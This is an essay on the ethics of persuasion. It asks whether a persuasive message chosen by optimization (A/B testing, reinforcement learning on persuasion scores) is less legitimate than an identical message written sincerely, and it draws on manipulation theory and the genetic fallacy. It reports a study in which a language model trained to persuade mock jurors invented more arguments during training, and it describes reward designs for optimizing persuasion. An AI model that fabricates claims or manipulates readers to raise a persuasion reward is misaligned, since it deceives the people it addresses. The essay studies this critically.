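# The identical-message objection to judging persuasion by its origin

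## Optimized messages and the ways of judging them

The identical-message objection is an argument in the ethics of persuasion about texts that a person or a machine chose because they work, such as advertisements, fundraising emails, campaign messages and a chatbot's replies. Many people find such texts suspect for that reason alone, and some call them manipulative even when every sentence is true. Defenders of the objection answer that a sincere writer could have written the same text, and that readers are then treated alike in both cases. They argue that condemning only the optimized text commits the genetic fallacy, which is accepting or rejecting something because of an origin that has no bearing on its merit.

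The argument is easily muddled if "message" can mean both the words and the act of sending them. Here, a message is a text as a reader receives it, considered apart from who sent it and how it came about. A sending is the act of putting a message before a reader, and it has an agent, an aim and a history as well as a text. An optimized message is one that somebody chose or generated because it scored highest on a measure of persuasive effect, such as sign-ups or change in belief. On a content-based view, a message's legitimacy depends only on its content and its effect on the reader, whereas on a process-based view it can also depend on how the message came about.

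### Selecting a text and training a writer

One way to optimize a message is to write many versions, test them on readers and keep the one that works best. Marketers did this before language models existed, usually with a few human-written versions and an A/B test, which shows each version to a randomly chosen group and compares the responses. Language models can now produce new versions at almost no cost, so the main constraint is finding readers to test them on.

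Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, describe how Meta, the owner of Facebook, does this for advertisements. A person writes a starting text, and a language model writes five variants meant to beat it. A smaller model then ranks the five. It learned to rank from past A/B tests, and it estimates the chance that text $H$ outperforms text $L$, given a reference text $M$, as

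$$P(H \succ L \mid M) = \sigma\big(s(H;M) - s(L;M)\big),$$

where $s$ is a learned score and $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The language model sees the ranking and writes five more variants, and the ranker orders all ten. After several such runs in parallel, the best text of each goes to a human reviewer and then into a live test. At first the test shows every text equally often. Later it gives more of the traffic to the texts that look likeliest to be best.

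Meta's main test compared 50 texts, ten written by people and forty refined by the model. A refined text won, with 45.1% more engagement than the best human one, while the text that the ranker had scored highest came 43rd. The winner was determined by readers' responses, and nobody involved needed a theory of why it won.

The alternative is to change the writer. In reinforcement learning, a model produces text and receives a number as its reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-reward text becomes more likely. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, did this with mock trials built from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One language model, the sender, plays the prosecutor. Another, the receiver, plays a juror and reports a probability of conviction after each of three rounds.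 The sender's reward is

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the juror's belief at the start, $\mu_3$ the belief after round three, and $r_f$ a score for keeping to the required format. A juror who moves from 0.1 to 0.8 therefore earns the prosecutor 0.7 plus a small bonus for format. The prosecutor earns the same 0.7 whether the arguments rested on the evidence or on inventions, and inventions did multiply during training.

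Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, define the reward a little differently, as the value of the receiver's final choice minus the value the sender could have expected without sending anything. The receiver is again a language model, which stays fixed while the sender learns.

Human readers can also supply the reward indirectly. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained an ad-writing model, AdLlama, using clicks on past Facebook ads. They collected pairs of ads that differed only in their wording and marked the one with more clicks per view as the better. From these pairs they built a reward model, which scores texts. They then trained AdLlama to write ads that score well on the reward model, with deductions for length and for drifting too far from the model it started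 as.

The two methods can also be combined. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on 56,283 political conversations between people and a chatbot to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. During later conversations, the system generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is selection, but the person in the conversation never sees the rejected replies, because the system chooses among them using a model trained on earlier conversations.

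What an outsider could later check depends partly on where the optimization happens. Selection chooses among versions of one text without changing the writer, so the rejected versions exist and someone could read them. Training changes the writer, which affects every text it produces afterwards, including texts no one ever tested, and there may be no rejected versions of any particular text.

### The pension letter

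In a hypothetical case, an adviser writes a short letter urging savers to move their pensions to a fund, and she gives the facts she thinks matter. Elsewhere, a system tests 1,000 variants of a letter for the same fund and sends the one that brings in the most sign-ups. The two letters are identical word for word, and neither contains anything about fees.

Fees can be a serious omission. If the new fund charges one percentage point a year more than the old one and performs no better, a saver who moves existing savings into it and leaves them there for thirty years ends up with about a quarter less. The case leaves open how high the fees are and whether the savers already know them.

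The gap has a different explanation in each case. The adviser left out fees because she didn't think they mattered, and she may have been wrong, even carelessly wrong. The system made no judgment about whether fees mattered. Perhaps some of the thousand variants included the fees and lost, or perhaps none did. Either way, the variants were scored by sign-ups, so savers' interest in knowing about fees could affect the result only by changing how many people signed up. There is some reason to expect gaps of this kind. Cheng and You note that a sender who carefully chooses which part of the truth to reveal often persuades better than one who reveals all of it or none, and can do so without deceiving anybody.

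Optimization can produce a word-for-word match simply by selecting a text that a person wrote. Ten of the 50 texts in Meta's test were human-written, and if one of those had won, the optimized message would have been a copywriter's own text. Similarly, the adviser's letter could be among the thousand variants and win. Real cases can also mix optimization with sincerity. Advertisers who use AdLlama choose among its suggestions and may edit them, so an advertiser who picks the version closest to what she already wanted to tell people is sending an optimized message for a sincere reason. The pension case excludes such mixtures by comparing two identical letters, one with a sincere history and the other with an optimized history.

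### What a theory of manipulation tests for

Manipulation is, roughly, influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, and most people think it is usually wrong. The philosopher Robert Noggle remarks in *Manipulation in Politics* (2021) that coercion and rational persuasion are fairly easy to characterize but manipulation is not. Examples of it vary widely. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Irving wants Tonya to do one thing rather than another, and his possible tactics include nagging her, making her doubt her own judgment, threatening to sulk, and playing up something she fears.

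Noggle sorts the common accounts into three families, which Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) take up in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*.

- **Bypassing reason.** Manipulation is influence that fails to engage the target's capacity to reason, or to engage it properly.
- **Trickery.** Manipulation is an attempt to give someone a belief, desire or emotion that is faulty by the manipulator's own standards. Iago, who leads Othello to believe a falsehood about Desdemona, is the stock example.
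- **Pressure.** Manipulation is a push toward what the manipulator wants that stops short of coercion, as in nagging or emotional blackmail.

Each account has trouble with cases that another handles well. Someone who gives in to emotional blackmail may be responding sensibly to a real threat, without falling short of any standard. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, count this against the trickery account.

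For the two pension letters, it helps to re-sort the theories by what an investigator would have to inspect to decide whether someone had been manipulated.

On some theories, whether a message is manipulative depends only on its text and its reader. This is true of theories that define manipulation as bypassing reason, since whether a letter engages a saver's reason depends on the letter and the saver. It is also true of theories that define manipulation as pressure, at least where the pressure is in the words. Jongepier and Klenk also describe outcome views, on which manipulation consists in a result such as damage to the target's interests or a loss of autonomy. None of these theories can distinguish the adviser's letter from the system's if the same readers receive them in the same circumstances, so if the missing fees make one letter manipulative, they make both manipulative.

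Accounts of manipulation as hidden influence are harder to classify. A saver who opens either letter can see that it urges him to switch funds, but not whether a system tried a thousand versions first. It is debatable whether this makes him unaware of *how* the letter influences him. The words presumably work on him in the same way in both cases, though he does not know why these words reached him.

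On other theories, whether a message is manipulative depends on the sender's state of mind. Noggle's own version of the trickery account is one of these, and *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* takes its title from this feature. *Interpersonal Manipulation* summarizes the account as judging manipulators by the norms they themselves believe in. The adviser would be tricking her readers only if she thought savers ought to weigh the fees and hoped they would not. She doesn't think savers ought to weigh them, so on this account she is not tricking her readers.

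Michael Klenk's rival theory is the indifference view. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) defines manipulation as influence toward a goal where the aim of revealing reasons to the target does not explain the choice of means. A manipulator therefore need not wish to mislead. Jongepier and Klenk illustrate this with the philosopher Moti Gorin's case of a politician who cares nothing for the environment but learns that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins office. The arguments are sound and the voters reason well, but it still looks like manipulation because the politician uses the voters purely as instruments. The indifference view counts the system's pension letters as manipulative but not the adviser's, because she chose her sentences believing that they gave savers reasons, while the system's were selected because they brought sign-ups.

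A theory that judges influence by the sender's motive is hard to apply when the sender has no mind. Many philosophers hold that only a being capable of intentions can manipulate, in which case the manipulator, if there is one, is the company that set up the test. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) considers function instead of motive, so an influence can count as manipulative when the means used does not have the function of revealing reasons.

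Few definitions make production history decisive by itself. Carroll and colleagues come closest to examining it directly, in their discussion of incentives. A system has an incentive for some behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward in training, so the sign-up score gives a letter-writing system an incentive to leave out whatever puts savers off. But they don't treat an incentive as sufficient or necessary for manipulation. A system may never act on its incentive, and an untrained system with random settings could, by an extremely unlikely accident, behave in a maximally manipulative way. The second point resembles the identical-message objection, because it imagines the same behaviour without the usual history. Carroll and colleagues still want to watch incentives closely, because they expect them to cause a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn in practice. That makes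 production history a good place to look for the cause of manipulation, which is a weaker claim than saying that the history makes a message manipulative.

### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (Google DeepMind, 2024) distinguishes outcome harms, which come from what a person ends up believing or doing, from process harms, which come from the manipulative elements in how they were persuaded. In this scheme, rational persuasion can lead to outcome harms, since a person can follow good arguments to a bad result, but it involves no process harm. Manipulation always involves process harm, even if everything turns out well, because it damages the target's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking.

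*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) contrasts two uses of AI in healthcare. One model gives a patient facts that lead to a well-informed decision, and another uses fear to push the patient into a harmful one. If the frightened patient had happened to choose well, there would still be process harm, even without outcome harm.

"Process" here means how a text works on its reader, not how someone produced it. DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) sets out to assess process as well as outcome, and King describes part of the work as counting manipulative tactics in conversation transcripts. Such a count would give the same number for both pension letters. The outcome harm would also match if the same savers moved the same pots and paid the same fees. Judging the letters by how they were produced requires knowing about the thousand variants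 and the sign-up score, which don't appear in a transcript.

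## The case for judging identical messages alike

A defender of the identical-message objection would say that a transcript leaves out the thousand variants because they don't matter. Philosophers have defended parts of this thought separately, but nobody seems to have published the whole of it, so the following argument is a reconstruction. For the pension letters it runs:

1. The adviser's letter and the system's letter share every word.
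2. A saver who reads either one gets the same reasons, and either one affects him in the same way.
3. So the only difference between the letters lies in the past, in how each came to exist.
4. A difference that lies only in the past cannot make one letter legitimate and the other illegitimate.
5. So both letters are legitimate, or neither is.

The argument requires the same verdict on both letters, but that verdict can be unfavourable. Someone who thinks that any letter about moving a pension has to mention fees can accept every step and condemn both the adviser and the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which an algorithm tests different notifications and layouts on a platform's users and keeps whatever raises engagement or sales. It could easily end up with features that we would call manipulative if a designer had chosen them on purpose. Anyone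 who concludes that the algorithm manipulates its users is reasoning as a defender of the objection does, from the same influence to the same verdict, though here the verdict is unfavourable.

### Why someone would accept the premises

The shared wording is a harmless stipulation, because a system can select a text that a person wrote. The argument requires only that such a match be possible, not common.

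A familiar point in logic implies that the two letters give the same reasons. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002), the philosopher Kevin Klement notes that a statement's truth depends on its content, and an argument's soundness on its validity and the truth of its premises, regardless of who makes it or why. (Most of the paper is about exceptions to the rule against judging beliefs by their origins, and these bear on the charge of genetic fallacy.) If the letter claims that the new fund earned 6% a year over the past decade, the fund's records settle whether that is true.

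If a mail room mixed up the two piles of letters, no saver would notice, and nobody could work out afterwards by studying the savers who had received which. A critic who thinks that only the system's letters manipulate people has to say that some of these savers were manipulated and the rest weren't, although nothing about their beliefs, reasoning or pension balances distinguishes the two groups.

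The claim about the past is harder to defend. Two pills can contain the same dose of the same compound even if a chemist designed one from a theory of the disease and a laboratory found the other by screening thousands of compounds. A doctor has no reason to prefer either. But if one of two identical bicycles was stolen, a buyer who finds out shouldn't keep it. History therefore matters in some cases, so a defender of the objection has to argue that the legitimacy of a message is more like the safety of a pill than the ownership of a bicycle.

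A decent argument for judging identical messages alike is that the system's letter differs from a stolen bicycle. The thief violated someone's right, and that person still has a claim to the bicycle. The letter was chosen because it beat 999 others in a test. If one of the losing letters misled a reader during the test, that reader has a complaint, but the saver who later receives the winning letter can't make that complaint on their own behalf. A critic has to find something in the letter's history that gives this saver a complaint.

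### How much has to be identical

The argument changes a good deal with what the two letters have in common besides their words.

If the two messages have only their words in common, the claim that they have equal effects will often be false. The adviser might write to clients who were told all about the fees at their last meeting, while the system writes to the savers its records mark as most likely to sign up, the day after bad news about their old fund. Leaving out the fees does no harm to the adviser's clients but may cost the system's readers a lot of money.

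Identical messages can even differ in meaning. "I am confident that this fund will suit you" is a statement about the adviser if she signs it, but it is hard to know whom it is about if no person wrote or read it. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2024) points out in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that we tolerate lawyers and politicians professing confidence they may not have. Still, a saver who knows that his adviser means what she says has evidence that the same sentence from the system wouldn't give him.

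The *same-words* version of the argument is therefore weak. A critic of targeted political advertising can accept that a sincere volunteer might have written every word of an advertisement, because the critic's complaint is about who received it and when.

A stronger version, the *same-reading* version, also fixes the audience, the timing and the effect on each reader. The claim about equal effects is then true by definition, but the sender's knowledge and aims can still differ when the letters are sent. The company behind the system may know that every variant that mentioned the fees did badly, while the adviser knows nothing of the kind. So we can't conclude that the letters differ only in their past unless the sender's state of mind has no bearing on whether a message is legitimate.

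Some cases suggest that a message's origin does matter. Gorin's politician gives voters good arguments for protecting an environment she cares nothing about, and a sincere environmentalist could make the same speech to the same crowd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses another case to challenge a common defence of nudges (small changes to how a choice is presented, meant to steer people without forcing them). A surgeon describing an operation has to start with either the 90% of patients who survive or the 10% who die. Some defenders of nudges infer that choosing the frame deliberately can't be manipulative, because the patient would get some frame anyway. One could say the same of letters, because every letter leaves something out.

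The encyclopedia's answer is the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a packed subway car where everyone is bumping into everyone else. Just before the door closes, Jones deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the car to make him late. A stranger who lost his balance could have given the rival the same push at the same moment, but it would still be odd to judge Jones and the stranger alike.

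A defender of the objection can reply that the push is distinct from Jones's act. In the same way, the company may act worse than the adviser in sending the letter, even though its message is no worse. This position is coherent, but it concedes a lot, because most people who complain about optimized persuasion object to what companies and campaigns *do*. They could accept that the text by itself is no worse than the adviser's.

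The most demanding version also holds the sender's knowledge and aims fixed. The pension case has to be changed to fit this *same-mind* version, because it isn't clear that the system knows or wants anything. Suppose the adviser writes her letter on Monday and loses it. On Tuesday an assistant hands her a draft that happens to match the lost letter word for word. Unknown to her, the draft beat 999 others in a test of sign-ups. She reads it, thinks it tells savers what they need to know, and sends it to the clients who would have received the first letter.

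Now the letters differ only in their past, and it is hard to see what she did wrong on Tuesday that would not also have been wrong on Monday. Even on Klenk's indifference view, under which the system's letters are wrong, she seems to have done nothing wrong, since she picked the draft because she believed it gave savers reasons.

The same-mind version leaves little of the original dispute. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whom the encyclopedia quotes, argues that a person can manipulate by aiming to get others to do what she wants while being reckless about how she does it. That fairly describes a company that sends out whatever scores highest, but not the adviser on Tuesday. Fixing the sender's state of mind removes the recklessness, and fixing the audience removes the targeting, which leaves only the fact that a score picked the words. Few critics object to that alone, so the same-mind version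 can succeed completely without answering most of their criticisms of real campaigns. One remaining worry is that a sign-up score may favour letters with certain kinds of gap, whatever the adviser thinks of them.

### Theories that leave out the sender's mind

So the same-reading version is the one worth arguing about. It depends on a theory in which the sender's knowledge and aims make no difference, and several theories come close to meeting that condition.

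One argument for judging identical messages alike comes from a disagreement among people who think of manipulation as trickery. They disagree about whose standards determine whether a belief, emotion or reason is faulty. Noggle uses the manipulator's standards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jason Hanna and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein think what matters is whether the target's new belief, emotion or reason is in fact faulty.

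*Interpersonal Manipulation* gives two reasons for preferring Noggle's choice. It keeps manipulation parallel to deception, which depends on what the deceiver believes to be true, and it avoids having to establish which norms for beliefs and emotions are objectively correct. Hanna and Sunstein do need such norms, so applying their standard to the pension letters requires deciding how much weight a saver ought to give to fees. Once that is decided, the standard gives the same answer for both letters. If it is a mistake to overlook a charge of one percentage point a year, both letters lead savers into that mistake, regardless of the adviser's good faith.

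Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, counts an attempt to influence someone as manipulative to the extent that it doesn't do enough to engage that person's ability to reflect and deliberate. The test is whether it actually does enough, whatever that person believes. One of his examples is a public health warning that people who fail to take some precaution will triple their chances of dying from heart disease, when their risk would go from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The warning is true, but Sunstein thinks it can still count as mildly manipulative. Presumably it would frighten readers just as much if a sincere nurse had written it without thinking about the baseline. In another of his examples, which is closer to the pension letters, a company promotes an expensive credit card by emphasizing its very low introductory rate.

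Hanna and Sunstein both still consider the sender's intent, though. Hanna's definition, which he may mean to cover only some kinds of manipulation, requires the "intentional use" of nonrational means that make the target's deliberation worse. Sunstein insists that manipulation must be intentional. He observes that snow and cold weather can change what people do without prompting much deliberation, but says it seems more useful to reserve the word "manipulation" for deliberate efforts.

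So under both accounts, we can judge what a letter does to a saver's reasoning without knowing about the sender, but we can't decide whether to call it manipulation until we do. The adviser wasn't using the omission of the fees as a means to anything. The company arguably intended to use whatever worked, without knowing what that would be.

Sunstein also says that a justified sense of betrayal is often a sign of manipulation. A saver who discovers the fees might be angry at his adviser's carelessness if he learns that she had thought them unimportant. If he learns instead about the thousand variants, he might well feel betrayed. A defender of the objection has to say that this extra resentment is unjustified, but nothing in Sunstein's account shows that it is.

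Tarsney goes further than either of them and defines manipulation by AI systems without reference to intention. He has two reasons. People disagree about whether these systems have beliefs and intentions, and nobody can reliably tell what a particular system intends. More importantly, the danger comes from the effects, whatever happens inside the system. A campaign might use a language model to write individual text messages to voters, and some could be misleading without anyone on the staff knowing or wanting it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* suggests that unintended manipulation may turn out to be a greater threat than deliberate manipulation by people using AI.

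Tarsney's definitions compare what a statement does to someone with what that person would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, meaning that she has seen all the relevant information available to humanity and has had enough time to think about it. He doesn't assume that she reasons well. A statement is deceptive about some question if it tends to move her beliefs further from the ones she would endorse under those conditions. In the simplest case, where $p$ is the probability she starts with, $p'$ the probability after the statement and $q$ the one she would endorse, the statement is deceptive if it tends to produce

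$$|p' - q| > |p - q|.$$

Suppose a saver thinks there is a 50% chance that moving his pension will leave him better off, but would say 20% if he knew all the facts, including the fees. A letter that raises his estimate to 80% is deceptive, because it moves him from 30 points away from his informed view to 60 points away. If the fees were trivial and his informed view were 90%, the same letter would move him from 40 points away to 10, and it wouldn't be deceptive.

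Manipulation is defined similarly, but in terms of choices. Suppose the saver would otherwise have left his pension alone. A letter that tends to make him move it is manipulative if, were he informed, he would think moving it was the worse choice.

These definitions fit the same-reading version of the objection very well. The two letters get the same verdict whenever they reach the same savers in the same circumstances, but can get different verdicts otherwise. The definitions also clear Gorin's politician, provided that well-informed voters would still have wanted to elect her. Some people will count this result against Tarsney, but a defender of the objection could answer that nothing was wrong with the speech and the problem is the politician's character.

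Tarsney, however, proposes the definitions as part of a case for holding AI-generated content to stricter standards than we usually apply to people, so he does not defend the whole objection. For example, we let a car maker boast about a safety award without mentioning that a rival won a more credible one. He argues that such practices do limited damage among humans because we have learned to expect them and because no one is vastly better at them than everyone else. Both conditions may fail to hold for AI systems, which can also produce persuasive text in enormous quantities.

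Tarsney therefore suggests that AI-generated content should come with a record of the model, the prompt and the unedited output. Under his proposals, the two pension letters could be equally misleading, but only the AI system's letter would need this record. Society might also tolerate the adviser's omission but not the system's. Treating the letters differently in these ways is compatible with the claim that they affect savers in the same way, but not with the conclusion that we must treat them alike.

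Sophie Gibert's *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023) supports the objection in another way. As W. Jared Parmer explains in *Manipulation in Work and Play* (2024), Gibert holds that manipulation is wrong only when, and only because, it infringes some other right of the target's. Most philosophers think instead that wrongful manipulation is wrong because of what it does to the target's reasoning. Gibert's evidence is a series of cases in which one person makes another's reasoning worse but doesn't seem to wrong them. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first, so that the prices of the ties and sweaters will seem low by comparison. A lawyer chooses an expert witness partly because he is charismatic and a family man. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, hoping that he'll start taking foolish risks.

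If Gibert is right, a critic of the system's letter has to name a right that the system's letter infringes and the adviser's doesn't. Testing a thousand variants doesn't obviously infringe any right of the saver who receives the winning one. The company would infringe one if it used his medical records without permission to target him, but he would have the same complaint if a person had then written to him by hand.

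Gibert's view doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because some rights may depend on the sender. In her example, Molly wants to date Tom and tells him, truthfully, that her friend Sue has only ever dated tall men. Tom isn't tall, and Molly hopes he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. According to Gibert, Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Like Molly's remark, the pension letters may be entirely true and still leave a saver wrongly believing that there is nothing to worry about on cost. If people have a right not to be misled, even by accident, both letters infringe it. If the right is only against being misled on purpose, Molly infringes it and the adviser doesn't, but whether the system's letter does depends on whose purpose counts.

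Gibert has no general theory of rights against interference that would settle this, so Parmer argues that her appeal to a right against being misled is ad hoc. He also doubts that her cases are as innocent as she thinks, because the ethics of such tactics in courtrooms and negotiations is controversial.

The human's message may even be the only one that violates a right. Patricia Greenspan suggests, according to the encyclopedia, that immoral manipulation violates the terms of a relationship, which vary between relationships. If clients are entitled to hear about fees from their own adviser but not from a stranger advertising to them, then the adviser's sincere letter infringes a right by omitting the fees, and the identical advertisement doesn't.

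### The writer who got there first

A practical argument also supports the objection. Suppose the adviser sends her letter in March, and in June the system happens to produce the same text, which wins a test against other letters. If winning makes a text illegitimate, her letter became illegitimate months after her clients read it, through nothing she did. Surely she doesn't have to withdraw it. If she did, a company could discredit any letter it disliked by testing it against weaker ones. It would be just as strange if a sincere author made a text legitimate, because a company could then clear its highest-scoring letter by searching old correspondence for someone who had once written the same thing.

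The problem could arise in practice. One way to enforce Tarsney's proposed disclosure rules is to keep records of what AI systems produce and compare suspect texts against them. This comparison would flag the adviser's letter once the system had produced an identical one. Hidden marks in the text might distinguish the two letters if the marks survived copying, but then the letters would no longer match exactly. Tarsney also thinks it may be impossible to hide much information in a few sentences.

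All this is a good reason not to attach the fault to the words. But a process-based critic can attach it to the act of sending them, since nothing the system does in June can change the history of the message the adviser sent in March.

The adviser's position is less comfortable if somebody tells her about the test, in which her text beat 999 others and the versions that stated the fees all did badly. Fewer savers seem to sign up once they have read about the fees, which is some evidence that they care about them. She now has a reason to reconsider leaving the fees out, and may well have to revise the letter before she sends it again. But the reason would be what the test taught her about savers, not that a machine had come up with the same words.

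## Whether judging a message by its origin is a genetic fallacy

Rejecting the adviser's letter merely because a machine produced the same words would be a clear case of the genetic fallacy. Defenders of the objection think critics make the same mistake about the system's letter. Whether they do depends on what the critics think the origin shows: that the letter is false, that savers have no good reason to believe it, or that the company was wrong to send it.

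### Discovery and justification

The philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel usually get the credit for naming the genetic fallacy. In their 1934 textbook, *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method*, they warned against supposing that the history of a science, an art or a social institution can replace an analysis of its logical structure. Mortimer Adler, reviewing Will Durant's *The Story of Philosophy* in 1926, had already complained of "the fallacy of genetic interpretation". All three objected to people who thought they had assessed a theory by explaining where it came from, and none of them was writing about persuasion.

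Hans Reichenbach supplied the standard vocabulary in 1938. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010) reports that he assigned the way a physicist finds a theorem to the *context of discovery*, and the way the physicist later presents it, setting out how the facts support it, to the *context of justification*. Wesley Salmon then defined the genetic fallacy as treating something from the context of discovery as if it belonged to the context of justification. Ward also reports Ronald Giere's suggestion that the distinction mattered to Reichenbach at the time because, if facts about the person who proposes a hypothesis have no bearing on its scientific validity, nobody can divide science into Jewish and Aryan kinds.

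Textbooks disagree about what the genetic fallacy covers. According to Klement, some count any verdict based on origins and others count only unfavourable ones, though the usual explanation, that origins are irrelevant, would rule out favourable verdicts as well. Favourable verdicts also matter here because a reader can trust a sincere letter too much, as well as trust an optimized one too little.

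In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found that people judged fallacious comments more favourably when told that a human had written them. They asked 505 people in the United States to rate how logical 32 comments on news stories were, on a five-point scale. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as a slippery slope or a hasty generalization. Some participants were told that a human had written the comments, and others that an AI had. Fallacious comments averaged 3.35 under the human label and 2.53 under the AI label, while sound comments got similar ratings under both. Another group, which saw no label, gave the fallacious comments an average of 2.40. So the AI label doesn't seem to have made readers harsher, but the human label made them more lenient, even though a comment's author doesn't affect whether its reasoning is fallacious.

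### Reliable and unreliable origins

Klement illustrates the fallacy with a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study shows that her constituents won't elect her otherwise. It would be fallacious to conclude from this that the position is wrong. If taking the position had lost her campaign contributions, we might admire her courage, but it would be just as fallacious to conclude that the position is right. Similarly, a belief that the cat is on the mat is true if the cat is on the mat, even if a blow to the head caused the belief.

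Origins can still be evidence, though. Klement defends arguments of this form:

1. Someone believes $p$ as a result of process $f$.
2. Process $f$ produces true beliefs much more often than false ones.
3. So $p$ is probably true.

Looking at a cat from a few feet away in daylight is a process of this kind, and it is not a fallacy to trust a belief because it came from a good look. In a stronger version of the argument, the fact that makes the belief true also helped cause the belief. This guarantees the conclusion but comes close to begging the question, because we have to know that the fact exists before we can say it caused anything.

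The same form of argument can discredit a belief if process $f$ produces *false* beliefs much more often than true ones. Klement calls such processes anti-reliable and thinks they are rare. His examples are teenagers determined to believe the opposite of everything their parents believe, and people who trust an astrologer's very detailed predictions about someone's life. Most bad ways of forming beliefs are merely haphazard. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time. Learning that a belief came from an eight-ball isn't evidence that it is false, because the belief is as likely to be true as if nobody had consulted the toy. This is why origins support beliefs more easily than they discredit them.

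Ward and the philosopher Maarten Boudry seem to disagree about a case of this sort. Ward imagines believing, as a symptom of paranoid schizophrenia, that someone is monitoring all his daily activities. To infer that the belief is false, we would need to know that beliefs with this cause are usually false, and Ward doubts that we do. People who worry about a sick man may well be keeping an eye on him. Boudry, in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy*, on the Blog of the APA, considers a friend who claims that the CIA is tapping his phone. Once you learn that the friend suffers from persecutory delusions, you stop taking the claim seriously. Both can be right. The illness doesn't have to be evidence against a wiretap, because the friend's word was your only reason to suspect one, and without it the chance of a wiretap drops back to what it is for anybody else, which is very low.

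Suppose the system's pension letter claims that the new fund earned 6% a year over the past decade. If every variant took that figure from the fund's records, the sign-up test doesn't affect whether it is true. But if the language model was free to vary the figure, and savers respond better to bigger numbers, the test will tend to pick exaggerations, and the process begins to look anti-reliable. The prosecutor that Wei and colleagues trained moved somewhat in this direction, inventing more as its training went on. We can't tell which situation we are in just from knowing that somebody optimized the letter. A critic needs to find out what the system could change and what readers respond to, and then work out how often the process produces false messages.

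In *How Genealogies Can Affect the Space of Reasons*, Queloz extends Klement's reasoning from beliefs to practices and allows that the way a practice came about can give us a reason to keep it, a reason to abandon it, or no reason either way. People can easily mistake having no reason either way for having a reason to abandon the practice. For example, a letter's win in a sign-up test gives savers no reason to trust its advice, but that alone doesn't give them a reason to think the advice is bad.

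Queloz also takes up Nicholas Smyth's warning about inferring what something does now from what it originally did. The inference works only if the original conditions still hold. Suppose a letter won its test because the savers who read it didn't know about the fees. If the adviser then sends it to clients who do know about the fees, the reason it won is a poor guide to how it affects them.

### Truth, justification and legitimacy

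The charge of fallacy is strongest against someone who uses a letter's origin to decide whether its claims are true. Ward imagines a man who believes that the cube root of 27 is 3 only because he hit his head as a child. His belief is still true, and a letter's claims about the fund's past returns are likewise true if they match the fund's records. Klement mentions only rather special exceptions, such as beliefs about their own causes.

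A claim's origin can still affect whether a reader is justified in believing it. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes the original cause of a belief from all the support it has now. The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but experiments have since established it so firmly that the dream no longer matters. Without such clear evidence, the source does matter. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a move, we can't carry out its search ourselves, so we trust the move because we know how the program searches.

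Boudry goes further and thinks the concept of a genetic fallacy is itself flawed. People rarely have a mathematical proof of what they believe, or anything like the evidence that smoking causes cancer, so finding out where their beliefs came from is often informative. This seems right as a point about justification. But Boudry also writes that a belief's origin is irrelevant to its truth *provided* that the believer has an independent justification. That condition doesn't belong there, because the origin is irrelevant to the truth with or without one. An independent justification makes the origin unnecessary as a clue to whether the belief is true.

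Savers are mostly in the Deep Blue position. They could look up the fund's past returns, but they can't easily judge whether it suits them, so they rely on the adviser having thought about it. "She wouldn't recommend this unless she believed it was good for people like me" is an argument from the letter's origin. Klement points out that anyone who argues from the best explanation of a belief has to face rival explanations, and that offering one is not a fallacy. If a saver takes the system's letter to be an expert's considered view, telling him that it won a sign-up test gives him a better explanation of why it recommends the fund. He then has one less reason to move his pension, though moving it may not be a mistake. Ward similarly advises using facts about origins to question an argument's premises, without expecting them to refute its conclusion.

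Most process-based critics object instead to the act of sending the message. For example, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, accept that online manipulation can cost people money but think the deeper harm is to their autonomy. Someone with this view can agree that every sentence in a message is true.

Gorin describes a politician who wins office with good arguments for protecting an environment she cares nothing about. Her case is nearly the same as that of Klement's politician, since both women take a position to get votes. But Klement asks whether the position is correct, which the motive can't settle, and Gorin asks whether the politician manipulated the voters. A voter could consistently think that the environmental policy is right and that the politician manipulated people into supporting it. That voter doesn't commit the fallacy Klement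 describes, because he infers nothing about the policy from the politician's motive.

He may still be wrong. He has to show that her motive bears on whether she manipulated anyone, and a defender of the objection will deny that it does. Calling his reasoning a genetic fallacy would assume that the defender is right. As Queloz observes, the relevance of a fact about origins is often what people are arguing about.

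### Properties that depend on the past

Some properties do depend on the past. In *Distributive Justice*, a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick compares justice in ownership with truth in logic. If someone *could* have deduced a conclusion from true premises by valid steps, the conclusion is true, whether or not anybody ever deduced it. Ownership, however, depends on what actually happened. A thief isn't entitled to what he stole just because his victims could have given it to him.

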